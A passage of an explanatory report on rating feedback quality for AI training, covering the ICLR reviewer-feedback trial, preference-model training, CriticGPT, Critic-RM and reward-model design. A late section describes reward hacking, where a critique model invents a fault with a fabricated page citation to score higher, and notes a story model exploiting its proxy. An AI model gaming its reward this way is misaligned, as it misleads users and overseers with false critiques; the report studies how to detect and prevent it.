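Random assignment makes the first two rows comparable, so being selected for comments caused an average increase of 14 words. The 80 words in the third row are for reviewers who chose to revise. They tended to submit early and may already have been more conscientious, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 80 and 2 to the comments.

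Authors wrote 6% more in reply to reviews randomly assigned to the feedback group, and the reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, but authors may need more words to answer a longer review. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

The direct evidence about quality comes from a small test in which two AI researchers compared the first and final versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which. They preferred the final version 89% of the time. The team had chosen these reviews from those that reviewers updated after receiving three or four AI comments and adopting more than 60% of them. The 89% therefore applies only to reviewers who took most of the advice. Zou and Thakkar leave out this restriction in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* when they write that the AI feedback improved reviews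 in 89% of cases.

Length could explain some of the preference. The padding in the NeurIPS experiment added nearly 500 words, compared with about 80 here, yet had a weaker effect. Length alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a preference as strong as 89%. But raters who see two versions of a review together can easily notice one extra sentence, and Thakkar and colleagues don't report using padded controls or any other adjustment for length.

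The blind test also included no revisions from the control group. People usually improve a text when they revise it, so blind raters might prefer the updated version of most of the 2,103 reviews that control reviewers revised without receiving comments. A fairer test would take a random sample of final reviews from both groups, including those nobody changed, and ask blind raters to check whether the criticisms were true.

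*Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, by Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, announced a survey of authors, reviewers and area chairs, but the paper on the trial gives no results from it. The trial is good evidence that prompt, specific comments lead some people to revise a piece of feedback. It did not test whether reviewers who had received comments later wrote better reviews without them, so it provides no evidence that they learned anything they could use next time.

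### Teaching people to choose as an algorithm assumes

The studies so far concern feedback on doctors, students, papers and grant applications. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to make the kind of choices that developers use in AI training, aiming to make those choices fit a *preference model*, a formula for how people choose between two options. An algorithm needs such a formula to infer what people value from their choices, and it will draw the wrong conclusions if they choose in some other way.

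Participants watched pairs of short clips from a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1, and reaching the goal earns 50. One model, *partial return*, assumes that people prefer the clip in which the vehicle earns more points. The other, *regret*, assumes that they prefer the clip with the smaller loss compared with the best possible moves. In both cases the probability of choosing the first clip is:

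P(first clip) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

For partial return, *d* is the first clip's points minus the second's. For regret, it is the second clip's loss minus the first's.

Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In clip A, it makes four moves, collects two coins and ends still ten moves from the goal. In clip B, it makes four moves straight towards the goal and collects nothing. A earns −2 points and B earns −4, so the partial return model gives A an 88% chance of being chosen. But after A the vehicle can finish with a total of at most 38 points, compared with 40 after B. A therefore has a regret of 2 and B has a regret of 0, so the regret model gives B an 88% chance of being chosen.

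The researchers tried three ways of influencing people's choices. They showed each clip's points (its partial return) or regret on the screen, trained people to calculate one of the two, or changed the question. They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage choices based on partial return, which path "reflects better decision-making" to encourage choices based on regret, and which path people preferred in the control group. They also repeated the training experiment with a second game to see whether people would apply their training to it.

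| Intervention | People per group | Closer fit to partial return? | Closer fit to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

Developers couldn't use the display because it requires knowing in advance the values that the algorithm is trying to learn. Training is more practical, but the trained groups also answered a question worded for their model, so the effect of training alone is unclear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out before they reached the new game. Participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Even without training, people's choices fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

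In a version of the game with random teleports, neither of two new wordings significantly moved choices towards its intended model, and one moved them towards the other model. Developers who reword a question should therefore test the effect of the new wording.

These results are tentative because most groups had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests compare individual choices, and each person made up to 50, so we can infer little from the small p-values about how much other people would vary.

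The researchers also had an algorithm learn the game's values from people's choices, then checked how well a vehicle would do if it followed those values. Influencing people usually helped. The exception was training in partial return, which made people's choices fit the model much better but produced worse results than no training. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering values from such choices.

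People's choices can fit a model better without their judgement improving. Someone trained in partial return, for example, should choose clip A, even though it leaves the vehicle two points worse off. Everyone in the experiment also knew how many points each event was worth, whereas people who compare chatbot answers have to decide for themselves what makes an answer good. The two models differ little for single answers, so the results matter more for rating long sequences of actions, such as an AI agent's.

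### Learning the form without the judgement

Rubric training carries a similar risk. A provider who has just taken the course may write critiques that seem to meet every rubric criterion but misidentify the error, like the courteous one about the oven temperature, which blamed the order of the steps instead of the fraction.

Providers can raise their rubric scores without giving better feedback, even if they aren't trying to cheat. People can learn in an afternoon that a critique should name a consequence, but it may take years to learn enough about a subject to recognise its common errors. Paying providers by rubric score would make the problem worse, because it would give them a reason to practise the form of a good critique.

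In one possible example from the ICLR trial, a reviewer had complained that a paper covered few visual tasks. The AI system suggested two questions about extending the method, and the reviewer pasted both word for word below the original complaint. The review became more specific and counted as having adopted the advice, but the reviewer may not have thought any harder about the paper.

Having to follow a form can also improve judgement. A provider who has to show evidence may look something up and discover that the answer was right after all. To find out which is happening, the team can compare performance on faulty and sound answers before and after the course, as in this invented example:

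| | Faults found, of 100 faulty answers | False alarms, of 100 sound answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both providers before training | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Provider C after training | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Provider D after training | 75 | 10 | 65 |

C and D find the same number of faults after training, but C has become more suspicious of every answer, while D has become better at telling faulty answers from sound ones. If every answer in the test were faulty, as every manuscript in the *BMJ* trial was, C and D would look equally improved.

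The team can also plant some kinds of fault that the course didn't cover, and compare scores on announced tests with scores on ordinary work. Providers who do well only on the tests can give good feedback but do so only when they know they are being tested.

### A trial for AI feedback providers

To find out whether a course works, a developer should randomly assign people rather than critiques, because a provider who has taken the course can't set aside what they learned for some critiques. The ICLR experiment randomized by paper, so a reviewer with several papers could be in both groups and apply advice about one review to another. This would make the effect of the comments look smaller than it was.

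The control group should spend the same number of hours writing practice critiques but receive no comments on them, because practice alone may help. Both groups critique the same unseen answers shortly after training and again three to six months later. Raters who don't know which group wrote each critique score its quality, and the team checks whether critique length could explain any difference in scores between the groups. The control group can take the course after the trial.

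Every trial also needs an outcome test, such as planted faults or blind ratings of revised answers. Before the trial starts, the team should write down which result will decide whether the course worked. If rubric scores rise but revisions don't improve, the course has probably taught people to write feedback that fits the rubric without making it more useful.

The team should start the analysis by averaging each provider's scores. If ten providers write 50 critiques each, the sample size is still ten, and one unusually good critic can raise a group's average.

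The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect and the reliability of the scores. Suppose the course raises providers' true quality by half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation describes how much providers differ from one another. The gap between the groups in the Dutch study was about that large, though it may partly reflect who signed up. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a two-sided error rate of 5%:

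people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.5² × reliability)

The 1.96 comes from the error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Measurement error makes the effect look smaller, just as it weakens a correlation.

| Scores for each person | Reliability | Effect as it appears in the scores | People per group | Ratings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement | 1.00 | 0.50 | 63 | |
| One rating on each of ten critiques | 0.77 | 0.44 | 82 | 1,640 |
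| One rating on one critique | 0.25 | 0.25 | 251 | 502 |

The reliabilities in the last two rows come from the earlier invented example of ranking providers. Collecting one critique per person instead of ten requires three times as many people but less than a third as many ratings. A developer with thousands of crowdworkers might choose this design, but one who has to train every participant for a day, or who relies on scarce experts, would do better to collect ten critiques from each person.

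By the same formula, the mentoring trial, with 46 reviewers, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, even with perfect measurement, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful improvement.

Adjusting for baseline scores can reduce the number of people needed. If baseline scores correlate at 0.6 with later scores, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance, so about 53 people per group are enough instead of 82.

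Dropouts increase the number of people a trial must recruit. Renting and colleagues could analyse only 59% of their supervisors. If a trial of feedback providers lost the same share, it would have to start with about 139 people per group to finish with 82. If the providers who leave are the ones who find the course useless, the results will be biased, and recruiting more people won't correct that. The team should therefore ask everyone to take the retest, including those who gave up on the course, and analyse each person in their original group.

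## Training and testing critique and reward models

A developer can also use quality ratings without changing its feedback providers, either to select their best critiques or to train a model that writes better ones. Few studies have tested either idea directly. Most research on rubrics in AI training uses them to score answers, and scoring answers well doesn't show that a rubric or a rater can judge feedback.

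### Scoring answers and scoring feedback

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed, and it answers "28 December 1897." A rubric for answers might include "gives the right date", and a model that applied it would correctly fail this answer. One critic writes "The digits are the wrong way round, it was 1879", and another writes "The year is wrong, it was 1887." Both are right to reject the answer, but only the first gives the correct year, and a rater judging the quality of their feedback has to detect that difference.

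Like the RubricBench experiment, *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) studied rubrics for answers. Before training a reward model to use rubrics that a language model wrote for each question, Kawabata and Sugawara measured how much a rubric's quality matters. GPT-5 scored the rubrics, and two small models used them to choose between the answers in 300 difficult pairs.

| Rubric | Tulu3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
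|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| High-quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Low-quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Bad rubrics were worse than none. However, GPT-5's definition of rubric quality included how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of the gap follows from the definition.

For training, Kawabata and Sugawara replaced GPT-5's scores with a measure of each rubric's effect:

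margin = log(probability of the preferred answer) − log(probability of the other answer)

Suppose a model without a rubric gives the preferred answer a 40% chance of being better (a margin of −0.41). A rubric that raises this to 70% (0.85) counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 20% (−1.39) counts as misleading. A rubric that raises it to 45% counts as neither, because the model still chooses the wrong answer. One copy of the model then learned to write helpful rubrics, and another learned to judge whether a rubric was helpful and to ignore it if not.

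Compared with reward models that used no rubrics, the method raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3. With rubrics from a model four times as large, Qwen3 reached a similar 78.4%, but Tulu3 reached 70.4%, far above its 58.3%. The abstract's claim that the method lets an 8-billion-parameter model match the accuracy it would reach with the larger model's rubrics is therefore true of Qwen3 but not of Tulu3.

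This study did not measure the quality of human feedback, and its training data contained little or no such feedback. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a data set that GPT-4 annotated, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

### Four uses for quality ratings

1. To select or weight human feedback, quality raters score critiques blind. The team then trains on the critiques with the highest scores, or keeps them all and gives the better ones more influence.
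2. To reward a critique model, the team has it write several critiques of one answer. People score each critique against the rubric, or a model trained on their scores does so. Training then makes critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely.
3. To train a reward model on reasons, the team shows it two answers, a provider's choice and the provider's written explanation. The model learns to write an explanation before it chooses or gives a score. Quality ratings could decide which explanations it sees.
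4. To compare people with models, the team collects critiques of the same answers from both and has raters score them blind.

Weighting needs only a small change to the usual training formula. A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and training reduces this loss:

loss = −*w* × log σ(*r* of the preferred answer − *r* of the other answer)

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.0 and the other 0.5, it gives the preferred answer a 62% chance of winning. The loss is then 0.47 with a weight (*w*) of 1 and 1.42 with a weight of 3, so the higher weight makes this example change the model three times as much.

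*HelpSteer2-Preference* weights each comparison by how strongly annotators preferred one answer, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". This raised the reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. A developer could weight comparisons by quality rating instead, but that rating applies only to the written reason, and a provider who gives a bad reason may still have chosen the right answer.

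### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT is an early example of a critique model trained on people's ratings of critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors could consult a critique model while they worked, and the team asked them for bugs that the model missed at least once in three attempts.

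Each contractor then compared four critiques of the damaged code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own explanations. The rating form had six questions, each with a scale from 1 to 7:

- Does the critique point out the planted bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick?
- Does it contain a fake problem?
- How concise is it?
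- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Contractors recognised their own explanations and rated them more generously than independent raters did.

For the evaluation, the team hid the source of every critique and made sure that nobody rated their own. The human critics were contractors who worked on ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Because OpenAI measured the quality of human feedback blind and item by item, this is a closer precedent for the medical method than Wen and colleagues' critiques of critiques. But the paper compares people as a group with models, and doesn't score individual critics or use the ratings to decide whose feedback to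 keep.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs, and 62.8% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already caught. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1% for the second figure, and the more usual 95% interval would be about 58% to 67%. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they didn't know some of the specialised code libraries.

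Length may also have influenced the raters. In the training data, human critiques averaged 126 tokens (words or parts of words), while model critiques of the same code averaged 310. The team told raters to favour concise critiques, but the NeurIPS experiment on padded reviews shows that experienced people can still reward length. Raters may also have guessed from the length which critiques came from a model. The results for planted bugs are more convincing, because a rater with a description of the bug can check whether a critique mentions it.

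CriticGPT's critiques contained many more nitpicks and invented bugs than human critiques, though fewer than ChatGPT's. In another condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, often deleting comments and less often adding them. The edited critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone and had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own. Raters preferred them to unaided human critiques 60.4% of the time.

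The team could also choose how cautious CriticGPT should be. A search program produced 28 candidate critiques of each answer and selected the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus led to more complete critiques and more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for people who use the critiques to label training data. Finding out would mean collecting separate data and training a separate model for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

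McAleese and colleagues also found that contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. When there was no known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. The team trained some critique models only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code, and these models did much worse when GPT-4 evaluated them. The team suspects the less consistent ratings were the cause. If so, more reliable ratings produce better critique models. But the unaltered code also contained fewer serious bugs to learn from, which could explain the difference just as well.

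The team also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison isn't fair, because the 24% appears to cover only answers in which the model had reported a problem, and a confident but mistaken critique may have persuaded some reviewers.

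Results were less encouraging in a test with objectively correct answers. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was correct without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the model didn't significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues also assumed, but didn't test, that catching more bugs would improve training data and models. They warn that critique models could give all the labels the same new bias. The models are several generations out of date, so the win rates are mainly of historical interest.

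### Reward models that learn from reasons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is a rare opportunity to see whether people's reasons help a reward model, because annotators justified every choice in writing. The team trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on the same comparisons. One version learned to write the full justification, ending with a sentence such as "Response 1 is better". Another learned only that final sentence, and a third only the number of the better response. These are their scores on RewardBench:

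| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Final sentence | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Number only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

The model trained without the reasons scored higher overall, but most of the difference comes from reasoning tasks in mathematics and code, while the training data covered general conversation. On hard chat, which the team considers closest to its data, the model trained on full justifications scored 2.2 points higher. The team also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, so small gaps between models may not be meaningful. Conventional reward models, which score each answer without writing anything, reached up to 94.1.

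The team suspects that a model learns why one answer is better more effectively by working it out itself than from people's explanations. Another possibility is that many of the explanations were poor. Annotators had very little guidance on how to write them, and only about half of the explanations contained the word "because". Nobody rated their quality. The team sorted them by topic and removed those that didn't state a preference, but neither step would have caught an explanation with false reasons. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether good reasons would have helped.

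It does offer some evidence about selection by agreement. For each comparison, the team kept the three most similar judgements, and it discarded the comparison if those three still differed widely. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843, but the effect on the reward model is more informative. The model scored 93.7 on RewardBench with this filtering, 92.7 when the team kept the comparisons with wide disagreement, and 92.3 when the team used every judgement instead of the three most similar. Selecting by agreement seems to have helped slightly, though the training sets also differed in size.

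### Critiques that fit the preference label

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, avoided the cost of human critiques by having a model write them. Their method, Critic-RM, works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each answer in a pair and gives the answer a score from 1 to 10 with each critique.
2. The team keeps the pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average score. If the preferred answer averages 7.2 and the rejected one 6.5, the pair stays. If the averages are the other way round, it goes.
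3. The same model then rates the critiques and keeps the best two for each answer. In another version, it merges them into summaries.
4. The model trains first on writing the critiques that remain, then increasingly on predicting which answer people preferred.

On RewardBench, Critic-RM scored 89.6 with summaries and 90.5 with ranked critiques, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons scored 86.4. The gains are 3.2 to 4.1 points, and the improvement of 3.7% to 4.7% given in the paper is relative. Two other methods that added critiques without selecting among them in this way scored 87.3 and 87.6. Accuracy also fell when Yu and colleagues removed either the filtering of pairs or the refinement of critiques, so choosing among critiques seems to matter when a model writes them.

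The Critic-RM paper also had a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, use critiques to correct answers to reasoning problems. It reached 67.0% accuracy with critiques from the original 70B model and about 74% with critiques from Critic-RM. This is better evidence that the critiques are useful than the RewardBench scores are, because the 8B model was too weak to solve many of the problems by itself.

Yu and colleagues treated people's choices as correct, except in mathematics, where they used known answers, so they didn't measure the quality of human feedback. Their filter also has the weakness that Tang and colleagues found in judging critiques by their verdicts. A critique that rejects the worse answer for an invented reason still passes, because its verdict matches the label. The ranking step might remove such a critique, but only if the model that wrote it can detect that the reason is invented.

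### Going back to the expert during training

A reward model trained once can become unreliable as the language model changes. Ye and Benton studied how to correct it with fresh critiques. A *proxy*, an inexpensive reward model about as capable as the model in training, scores most of the answers, and an expert scores a small number. When the expert's scores start to fall while the proxy's are still rising, the team stops training, collects new critiques from the expert and uses them to update the proxy. Proxies that learn through fine-tuning were more robust and are updated at fixed intervals instead.

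They tried this with two writing tasks. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. The main measure was:

share of the gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score reached with expert scores throughout − starting score)

Training on the expert's scores throughout raised the stories by 39 points out of 100 and the plans by 18. A method that recovers 35% of the gap would therefore raise the stories by about 14 points and the plans by about 6.

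| What the proxy receives | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Expert critiques, through its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Expert critiques, through fine-tuning | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

The other rows are best read against the top row. For experiment plans, a proxy with expert critiques in its prompt did no better than one given none. Fine-tuning improved results greatly on both tasks.

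Written critiques were also more useful than scores alone. A proxy trained to reproduce the expert's critiques closed the whole gap for stories. When Ye and Benton used the same amount of data but kept only the scores, the story-writing model learned to exploit the proxy within 200 training steps of each update. A proxy trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both.

This seems to contradict the HelpSteer2-Preference result, but two differences between the experiments could explain why. Ye and Benton used long critiques that one expert model wrote in a consistent style, whereas many annotators wrote the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications with little guidance. HelpSteer2-Preference also used RewardBench, which measures accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Ye and Benton measured whether a proxy stays useful while another model is trained to score well on it, and detailed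 critiques may matter more for that.

Ye and Benton used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 as the experts, so they did not measure human feedback. Human experts might be less consistent or write shorter critiques. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data differed considerably.

### Checking an automated quality rater

People can't rate every critique that a model writes in training, so a model usually has to do most of the scoring. GPT-4 repeated the human evaluation for some of OpenAI's experiments, and Critic-RM ranks its own critiques. A developer needs to know how closely such a rater matches trained people before relying on it:

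1. Two or more trained people score a few hundred critiques separately and blind. The sample includes sound answers, planted faults and critiques by both people and models.
2. The team uses some of these critiques to write the automated rater's instructions and sets the rest aside. Critiques by the same provider, or of the same answer, all go in the same part.
3. Once the instructions are final, the automated rater scores the critiques that the team set aside.
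4. The team compares the scores on each item and uses the agreement between two people as the benchmark.

These results for the five-item rubric are invented:

| Item | Weighted kappa, two people | Weighted kappa, model and person | Model's average minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locates the fault | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.0 |
| Gives evidence | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.3 |
| States its importance | 0.74 | 0.76 | −0.2 |
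| Offers a workable correction | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.0 |
| Alleges no false fault | 0.72 | 0.31 | +0.5 |

The differences in the last column add up to zero, so the model's average total equals people's. A team that checked only totals would miss that the model overlooks false faults. Using the item scores, the team could let the model score the other four items, after correcting for its slight harshness on two of them, and have people score the item on false faults.

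Kappa doesn't show which mistakes the reward model makes, so the team should also count how many known false faults it catches. If it catches 20 out of 50, it will probably miss about 60% of the faults a critique model invents. The team should calculate this separately for plausible false faults that cite a source, because a critique model will learn to produce whichever kind the reward model misses.

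Good agreement on critiques written by people may not carry over to critiques written by a model, which tend to be longer and more fluent. Agreement may also fall during training, as the critique model starts to write in ways the original sample didn't contain. The team therefore needs new human ratings of recent critiques at regular intervals, as Ye and Benton's proxy needed new judgements from its expert.

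### When a critique model learns to exploit the rubric

Training a model to maximise a score can raise the score while lowering the quality it is meant to measure, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. Ye and Benton saw this with rubrics for stories. The proxy's scores rose almost to the maximum, but after the first update, rewriting the rubric brought little further improvement in the expert's scores. A critique model could exploit a rubric for feedback in much the same way.

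Suppose a chatbot correctly dates the Tay Bridge disaster to 28 December 1879. An honest critic writes, "Correct. The official inquiry's report gives the same date." Only the evidence and false-fault items count when an answer is sound, so this critique earns 4 points. A critique model instead outputs, "The date is wrong. Page 12 of the official inquiry's report puts the collapse on 27 December, so anyone who cites this answer will misdate the disaster. Change 28 to 27." If the automated rater accepts the invented page as real, it treats the answer as faulty, scores the critique on all five items and gives it 10 points.

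If a rater catches 40% of invented faults and scores them 0, but scores the rest 10, a critique that invents a fault averages 6 points (0.6 × 10), while an honest one gets 4. Training would then push the model towards inventing faults. Honest critiques would score higher on average only if the rater caught more than 60% of inventions.

When an answer is sound, using the average score per item instead of the total removes this incentive, because the honest critique then scores 2.0 and the invented one averages 1.2. But the incentive remains when the answer has a fault that the critique model can't find. If the model reports that it found nothing, its critique scores 2 points out of 10, or 0.4 per item, while an invented critique still averages 1.2.

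The team could also deduct points whenever the rater catches a false fault. At a catch rate of 40%, the deduction would have to exceed 10 points before an admission worth 2 points became the better choice. However, with large deductions, the model may stop mentioning faults unless it is nearly certain of them. CriticGPT showed a milder form of this trade-off. Reinforcement learning alone made it more precise, but it missed more faults, and the search for longer critiques partly made up for those misses.

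Checking critiques more thoroughly is safer than adjusting the rubric's points more finely. The rater could look up every source that a critique cites, and the team could include many answers that experts have confirmed are sound. The team can then use blind human ratings and revision tests on fresh answers to decide when to stop training. If the rubric score keeps rising while revisions get worse, the team should return to an earlier version of the critique model and correct the rubric or the rater before resuming training.

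### The missing experiment

None of these studies chose human critiques by blind quality rating and compared the result with other ways of choosing them. HelpSteer2-Preference selected by agreement between annotators, and so did HelpSteer3. Critic-RM selected model-written critiques by their fit with people's choices. A developer could make a direct comparison by extending the earlier test of training on critiques with high and low ratings:

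1. Five providers each critique the same 1,000 answers, some of which are sound. Most questions should have checkable answers, because on matters of value, selection by agreement removes minority views that may be reasonable.
2. Trained quality raters score all 5,000 critiques blind, with the expert's list of faults to hand.
3. The team builds three training sets, each with one critique of every answer. One set contains the critique with the highest quality rating. Another contains the critique whose verdict is closest to the other four, with ties broken at random. The last contains a critique chosen at random.
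4. The team trains several copies of the same model on each set.
5. All the copies critique new answers, written by a different model on different subjects. The team counts planted faults found and false alarms, and has a separate reviser correct the answers. A fresh group of raters judges the revisions blind.

Selecting critiques by quality rating might work better than selecting them by agreement. If one critique finds a fault that the other four missed, a rater with the list of faults should choose it, but selection by agreement would drop it. If such cases are rare, two of the training sets will contain mostly the same critiques and the copies trained on them will perform alike, so the team should report how many critiques the sets share.

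The team should also check which critics and what kinds of critiques each method selects. If highly rated critiques are longer, the model may improve only because it has more text to learn from, so the team should include another set of critiques of the same length for comparison. If a few excellent critics wrote most of the highly rated critiques, the model may pick up their blind spots. The team could test for this by limiting the number of critiques from each critic.

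If critiques with high ratings and critiques with high agreement train models equally well, and both do better than randomly chosen ones, developers can avoid paying quality raters. If the randomly chosen critiques do best, selecting by rating or agreement has probably removed useful variety.

Comparing training sets of equal size shows whether quality matters, but it doesn't account for the time spent on rating or the critiques discarded. If a critique takes 20 minutes to write and 5 to rate, writing and rating 5,000 takes as long as writing 6,250 without rating any. Selecting the best 1,000 then discards 4,000 of the 5,000. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore add two more training sets, one with all 6,250 unrated critiques and one with all 5,000 rated critiques weighted by quality. Training on the 1,000 best critiques might easily produce a better model than training on 1,000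 random ones, but a worse model than training on all 6,250.
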